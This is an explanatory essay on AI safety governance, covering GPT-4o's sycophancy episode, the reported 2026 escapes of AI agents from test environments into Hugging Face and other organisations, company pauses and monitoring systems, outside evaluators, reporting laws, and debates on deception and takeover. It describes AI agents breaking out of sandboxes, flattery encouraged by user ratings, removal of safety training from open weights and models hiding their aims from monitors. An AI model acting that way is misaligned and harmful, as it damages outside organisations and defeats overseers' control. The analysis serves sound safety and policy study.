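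OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation. During training, a scoring system rewards a model for good answers. For this update, the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. People tend to like agreement, so the new reward favoured flattery. It also weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and a small share of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. The company trusted these results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

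The trial failed because it measured whether people liked the new version, and if people enjoy flattery, that measure makes a flattering model look better. A trial ten times as large would have produced the same misleading result more precisely. De Havilland's fatigue tests on the Comet had also produced a reassuring figure that designers trusted too much.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, take testers' impressions more seriously, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

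OpenAI could easily restore the old version because GPT-4o ran on its own servers, but it could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Feedback also came quickly because the flattery was absurd enough to share. A milder tendency to agree with people might do harm for much longer before anyone noticed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to use it heavily.

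Companies can learn some of this before a release. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method it calls deployment simulation, which estimates how a new model will behave in use. One way to run such a test is to have the new model write replies in conversations that people had with an earlier model. This would probably have exposed the flattering version of GPT-4o, if someone had checked the replies for flattery. It would be less useful for finding harms that develop over months, because a recorded conversation can't show what a person would have said or done after a different reply.

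### Withdrawing a model that people are used to

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

Collingridge expected entrenchment to come from heavy investment and long-lived equipment, but emotional attachment among a small minority of users was enough to delay GPT-4o's withdrawal by six months, even though the model was only fifteen months old and a newer one was ready to replace it. This entrenchment was weak compared with the petrol industry's, and OpenAI might not have delayed if it had been withdrawing the model because of a proven danger. But people would probably be even more reluctant to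 give up a model that their work depended on.

A company that publishes a model's weights, or parameters, can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computer. If the company later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change or delete copies people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for everyone. Anyone who has the weights can also remove much of a model's safety training with a modest amount of further training.

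Developers of open-weight models therefore have to find serious faults before release. Before OpenAI published two such models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested how much harm that version could do.

Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model without the company's permission, much as university chemists could study CFCs without asking DuPont. Judging by the historical cases, this is an important advantage.

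### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack computer systems. Its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

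The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and announced this the next day.

Other companies then reported similar events. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of them. On 30 July Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest of these tests dated from April. On 18 September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. In June an OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September.

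| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | June | August | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Google's test breaches | May | By 18 September | Up to 4 months |

The feedback delay was probably close to zero in most of these cases, because companies normally record what their agents do during tests. Anthropic found its breaches by reviewing such records. Most of the time in the table is therefore response delay, when the evidence existed but nobody had looked at it. Fujitsu and the Post Office also held records that could have revealed Horizon's faults years earlier, although the AI cases led to nothing comparable to the Post Office's prosecutions.

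The companies could stop the tests as soon as they knew about the break-ins, so the decisions were reversible. The harm was partly reversible, since an organisation can replace a stolen password but cannot make private data secret again.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

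These incidents pose a problem for iterative deployment, which relies on users to notice faults. The incidents happened during tests that users could not see. Delaying a model's release also does not prevent harm that happens while the company is still testing it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field, and also during development for one with "Critical" capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cyber attacks.

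| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Just after the Hugging Face attack | Stopped research runs in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release |
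| Later in September | Paused training and testing of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that the company had not previously monitored every training and test run in which models could use tools. The company's new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

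If this works as planned, it will cut the response delay from nine days to about an hour. However, the 30 minutes start only when the system detects something, so an attack it misses could still go on for days. The monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face attack, giving models very hard tasks and watching whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. But less than a month later, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Good results from one model are weak evidence about the next, even when the two share a name. An AI company therefore has to check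 each new model again, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can correct a fault across a whole fleet of nearly identical aircraft.

The September pause followed a series of security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work within days, but outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of what stopped and why it was safe to start again. When the company slowed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

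### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and to define the requirements for each level before building a model at the level below. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model at the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original rule, and that its current policy did include thresholds for the fourth level.

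In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's argument that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead. When OpenAI announced its pause that August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed its own test breaches less than three weeks earlier.

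A change to a safety policy can be an improvement rather than a retreat. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should develop their safety rules as they develop their products, by publishing rough versions early and improving them, because waiting for mature research on the risks of AI could take decades. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, advised critics to ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

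Under this approach, a company may revise a rule because it found that the rule doesn't make anyone safer or because it found that the rule is expensive, and a reader comparing the old and new versions can't easily tell which. A promise to pause is also most useful when keeping it is expensive, so the promise is weak if the company can rewrite it at that point.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless used an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to call for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to check. He also thought that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars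 of damage within six to twelve months.

Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" for research on making models behave as intended. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, shared limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, backed him. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little to prevent harm during testing.

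### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders had already had one chance to examine such a failure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from another non-profit look at its internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three said the agents' findings were often wrong or missing important details.

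Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. They have kept the promise to different degrees. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic, which the company announced in October, with Apollo Research's work at OpenAI. Of the outside teams at OpenAI, Apollo Research has the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
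|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice and model designs | Internal Slack messages, and whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

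The details of METR's access come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs the company's approval before it can publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued the company. Among them, METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is checking some of the company's safety tests, and Goodfire is examining what happens inside the models during training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

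The limits on conversation may matter more than the limits on data. Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that employees are the people who show outsiders what they have missed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced the programme, it said assessors' access would include discussions with the researchers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needed.

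Employees may also be afraid to speak. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, and that the dismissals were frightening their former colleagues. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the evidence, but the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking either way.

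Even METR's access to Anthropic is much weaker than that of air accident investigators. Anthropic chose METR, decided what METR would see, and could end the arrangement.

### Legal duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

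The definition of such an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law may therefore not cover a break-in that hurt nobody, although nuclear operators and airlines now try to share reports of this kind of precursor.

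The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets such legal requirements, separately from its own Preparedness Framework.

These deadlines start when a company finds out about an incident. They can shorten a delay like the one between August, when OpenAI learned of the access to the Medicare portal, and September, when it told the government, but not the two months before August. They could even give a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents. A law meant to shorten the whole delay would also have to require monitoring.

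Laws also take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to a tree that needs a day to say hello, and AI to the impatient hobbits who want the tree's help. He points out that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies.

### The announcements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, saying that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready by then. It had also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found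 and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

The incidents of 2026 suggest how much such a wait might reveal. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, by which time Hugging Face had already raised the alarm. The access to the Medicare portal went undiscovered for about two months, and some of Anthropic's breaches for up to four. A 14-day wait would have ended before most of these incidents were discovered, while a 90-day wait would have been long enough for some. Researchers examining a model closely during the wait should find problems faster than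 people who are not looking for them, so 14 days may be more useful than this comparison suggests.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei also called for companies to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block their training as well as their release.

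In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of these proposals but doubts they would constrain companies much, since a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little. He also objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before building a model that crossed the next threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether the company could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The proposal would also limit how far AI could exceed human abilities, and these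 limits could change as safeguards improved.

This resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, since companies could go further only as evidence of safety arrived. It needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. Suppose a model gave a probability of one in four to the word that actually came next, and one in sixteen to the word after that. Its perplexity over those two words would be 8, the geometric mean of 4 and 16, which means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between eight equally likely words.

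Pachocki admits that these perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on which text the model has to predict and how the company divides it into pieces. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements that come from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time, but outsiders can't check the figures because OpenAI calculated them with internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

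### The case against slowing down

Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies were being as careful. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and investors to a less cautious rival, which would then have more influence over how AI develops. Anthropic made this serious argument in February, but every leading company can use it at the same time, and then none will slow down.

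The size of the risk depends on how far ahead a company is. Amodei says that only a few months separate the leading American companies, and that the best Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would therefore use up about an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China. One such delay seems tolerable, but waiting 60 to 90 days before each new generation could use up the whole lead within a few generations if Chinese companies didn't slow down too.

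Delay also holds back benefits. OpenAI plans to let security experts use Astra to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, but concedes that the model's extra safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. As with CrowdStrike's updates, people are exposed to attack while they wait for protection. Amodei himself calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

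The companies also have commercial reasons to keep going. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes investors' pressure on the company. Amodei acknowledged that holding models back had caused "costly delays". Delaying despite these pressures is a somewhat more convincing sign that the company means what it says, though it doesn't show that six weeks is long enough.

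Shared rules would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI wants companies to keep competing while they work together on safety standards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But rivals who agree to hold back products may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

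The American government has so far refused to slow the industry. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Later that month, Trump and the heads of several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast they can build or release new models.

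## Does trial and error still work for advanced AI?

The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, so AI companies could stop their tests, look for the causes and change their methods. Some researchers think this way of learning will fail for AI systems that are much more capable than people. People might be unable to correct such a system after its first serious failure, and milder failures beforehand might not show what would go wrong. Other researchers expect plenty of useful warnings. The two groups disagree mainly about how much people can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones.

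### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the sceptical argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. The argument has three steps:

- A sufficiently capable misaligned system could kill everyone, so nobody would be left to correct it.
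- Developers can safely make mistakes only with weaker systems, which may not reveal the faults of stronger ones.
- Developers must therefore get alignment right on their first attempt at a system that could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He writes that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

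The claim that an AI could kill everyone is the hardest to test. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which then build tiny machines that spread around the world. Nobody knows whether any AI could do this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even an enormous disaster would not necessarily cause extinction, because people live in many different places and some might stop the disaster, survive it or rebuild afterwards. Anyone who argues that an AI could cause extinction has to explain why none of this would happen.

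Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower kind of permanent loss, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take back control. This resembles Collingridge's entrenchment and might happen without any one critical attempt.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the claim about weaker systems in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In online material for the book, they imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would be a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob's good behavior while the townspeople can still beat him up is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI might behave well only as long as people could shut it down.

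Deception is one fault that a weak system may not have. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of all serious alignment problems will first appear even later than deception does, assuming deception is typical in how early it appears.

Yudkowsky argues that if the leading companies built only weak systems, they would postpone the critical attempt but not prevent it. He says somebody else would soon build a stronger system, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading.

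According to a Lawfare review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third question matters most for whether trial and error still works.

### More ordinary ways for feedback to fail

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that trial and error could also fail without a sudden jump in capability or a deceptive AI. In one of his examples, a manager pays programmers a bonus when their software produces fewer error messages. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks AI companies do something similar when they train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This removes the faults that raters notice but keeps the ones they miss.

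The flattering version of GPT-4o, which users' ratings had encouraged, partly supports him, but the public noticed the problem within hours. The manager's bonus would also do less harm if independent testers counted the errors. Hidden faults are most dangerous when a company uses the same measure to train a model and to check it.

Wentworth describes several other failures:

- Nobody asks the right question. An AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb.
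- Nobody can check the answer. A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another insists that the process is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little to tell who is right.
- The harm appears too late. Wentworth's own example is leaded petrol.
- People don't know what they want. A voter can't find out by trial and error whether a candidate would help to create the kind of society she hopes for.

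Wentworth considers the objection that organisations have always hidden their problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

Critics replied that he treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. The same training can fix some faults and hide others, so it may still make a system safer on balance.

### How much can developers learn beforehand?

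Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that developers must get alignment right on the critical attempt. But he objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that developers can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky himself writes that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. How well those lessons carry over to stronger systems remains in dispute.

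In this example with invented numbers, developers must solve ten alignment problems. They have a 95 per cent chance of solving each problem that appears in weak systems, because they can try again if they fail. The other problems first appear in a dangerous system, so the developers must solve them on the first try. The table gives the chance of solving all ten.

| Problems that appear only in a dangerous system | Chance of success if lessons carry over poorly (50% per unseen problem) | Chance of success if they carry over well (80% per unseen problem) |
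|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 9% | 36% |
| 5 | 2% | 25% |

If half the problems stay hidden, as Yudkowsky guesses, better lessons from weak systems raise the chance of success about tenfold, but only to one in four. The calculation assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that the problems are independent and that leaving even one unsolved is fatal.

Developers can try to produce dangerous behaviour in weak systems and study it there. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if they correctly predict which problems will appear later, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in a stronger system.

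Some alignment researchers at AI companies also think the hardest test is still to come. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike of Anthropic saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models "aren't really superhuman yet".

### Two calculations by weapons scientists

When engineers can't run a trial safely, they have to rely on theory. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) suggests that the bomb's history may be useful to people developing AI. American weapons scientists twice made calculations that many lives depended on, and got one right and one badly wrong.

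Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, according to Nautilus. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the whole atmosphere could burn. His colleagues compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) reports that the losses were far greater, so any reaction would die out.

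Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, told John Horgan in an interview that he had been completely certain of this at the time of the test. But Horgan also reports, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, allegedly approved the test after calculating a tiny chance of disaster. Three physicists, including Teller, wrote up the argument in 1946. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but noted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

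The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, though perhaps not entirely for the right reasons. A commenter on *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* argues that they used some wrong measurements and left out processes that later proved important.

The chance that a calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Suppose physicists calculate that a nuclear test cannot ignite the atmosphere, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a one in 100 chance of ignition if they have. The risk of ignition is then one in 100,000. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* notes that Ord and others have called the first atomic test reckless for this reason, but it rightly praises the scientists for checking at all.

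On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, they expected an explosion of about six megatons and got about fifteen. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. A contributor to *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?*, an online discussion among physicists, explains that the designers thought only the rarer form would produce tritium, a type of hydrogen that fuses easily, but the more common form produced it too.

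Radioactive fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 110 miles away. The National Security Archive's *It's the 70th anniversary of the Castle Bravo nuclear test* (2024) recounts that the fallout looked like snow and that children played in it. Rongelap became uninhabitable. The fallout also sickened 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died.

The United States had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but that test could not reveal the mistake because the earlier bomb used liquid deuterium instead of lithium. Yudkowsky has a similar fear about AI, that success with earlier systems could be a poor guide to a new generation.

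Physicists could also get many details wrong and still correctly rule out ignition, because they only had to show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. To predict Bravo's yield, however, they had to know every important reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a strong theory sometimes succeed the first time, but argue that AI researchers have no comparable theory. No one has yet shown that advanced AI has a safety margin like the one physicists found for atmospheric ignition.

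Ord compared the two calculations in an earlier book, *The Precipice* (2020). He thought that scientists with this record were not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he didn't conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been 50 per cent.

### Gradual progress and a deadline

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that developers will have many attempts before a failure could end the world. He expects AI to improve gradually. He thinks that if models were becoming more deceptive, people would see increasingly harmful failures long before any model could take over. He adds that humanity could still waste all its chances.

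Barak argues that an AI takeover could come without warning only if deceptive models hid their aims perfectly, although current models do nothing perfectly. One generation would also have to pass up its own chances to take over so that a later one could succeed. With many copies in use, some would probably give themselves away. A model that did so once in 100,000 tasks and performed ten million tasks a day would slip a hundred times a day. Somebody would still have to recognise these slips, which can be hard when each observer sees only one or two cases, as doctors did with thalidomide.

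Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between mistakes that people can learn from and those where "failure kills the observer". Even if capability rises smoothly, it may eventually reach a point where people wouldn't survive a mistake.

One commenter on Barak's essay described a case in which models can reliably hide their aims at a much lower level of capability than they would need to take over. Researchers could then study deception only in models too weak to hide it, but their methods would have to work on far stronger ones. The strength of Barak's argument depends on whether models can do visible harm well before they can reliably hide their aims.

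Even if progress is gradual, developers have limited time to learn from their mistakes before the first dangerous generation arrives, and nobody knows how much. If they release a new generation every six months and the first dangerous one is three years away, they have about six attempts. They would have less time for each if AI sped up its own development. Barak gives the example of a model that takes eight months to train, followed by successors that take four months, two months and so on. Every later generation would then arrive within eight months of the first.

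In 2025 Barak saw no sign that progress was heading this way. A year later, Amodei cited AI's growing role in AI development as a reason to slow down. Under either view, extra time between model generations is useful as long as researchers spend it studying existing models.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that society gets only one decisive attempt at advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that its largest effects on society will take decades to arrive.

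They base this on how slowly organisations change, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Electricity did little for productivity in the forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only gradually.

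Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution protects people. An organisation will normally want an AI system to do well at minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. They consider deception an engineering problem that AI can help to detect. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show that the true risk is zero.

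One of their examples shows the limits of testing. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals could find and correct this fault, but only after using the tool on patients.

Because risks are hard to foresee, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, in roughly Wildavsky's sense, than limit who can build powerful AI. They recommend incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyber attacks, which would help however AI develops. Restrictions on developers could leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one fault affects them all, as happened with CrowdStrike's update. They acknowledge that some of their other proposals, such as releasing more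 open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

The incidents of 2026 don't fit this account well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to come mainly from deployment, but in these incidents AI agents broke into other organisations during tests. Hugging Face had never decided to trust OpenAI's agents with anything. A hospital can protect itself from a bad sepsis tool by refusing to buy it, but it has no such choice when another company's AI attacks it.

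Other facts fit their account better. Hugging Face detected the attack, the damage was limited, and stronger computer security would help against both human and AI attackers. But their case now depends more on whether defences improve as fast as the agents do than on how fast organisations adopt AI.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may impose useless or harmful rules, while governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

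Anthropic's position has changed for this reason. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws could have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. By 2026 he thought the evidence justified compulsory testing, but worried that government measures were already at least a year behind.

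He would hold off on even stricter rules until AI becomes more dangerous. This makes sense only if the first convincing evidence appears early enough for governments to respond before the harm occurs. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a little over two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, which was quick for a treaty, but AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. If Yudkowsky is right, the evidence that would justify the strictest rules may come only from a disaster that humanity doesn't survive.

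Cost-benefit analysis doesn't easily settle the question. Talbot Page's rule for acting on a warning requires an estimate of how likely the warning is to be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more.

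Governments can ease the dilemma by starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for incident reports and independent access to models. These would do relatively little harm if the danger turned out to be small. Governments can also prepare stricter rules in advance and decide what evidence would bring them into force, which would shorten the response delay. Neither step would help much against a failure that gives no warning.

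### Were the 2026 incidents useful warnings?

If Barak is right, people should see moderate harm before extreme harm, and correct the causes of the moderate harm when they see it. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work and began monitoring its agents more closely, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted outside evaluators, and Anthropic delayed its next model. The companies did this after break-ins that apparently killed nobody, whereas the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until two crashes had killed 346 people.

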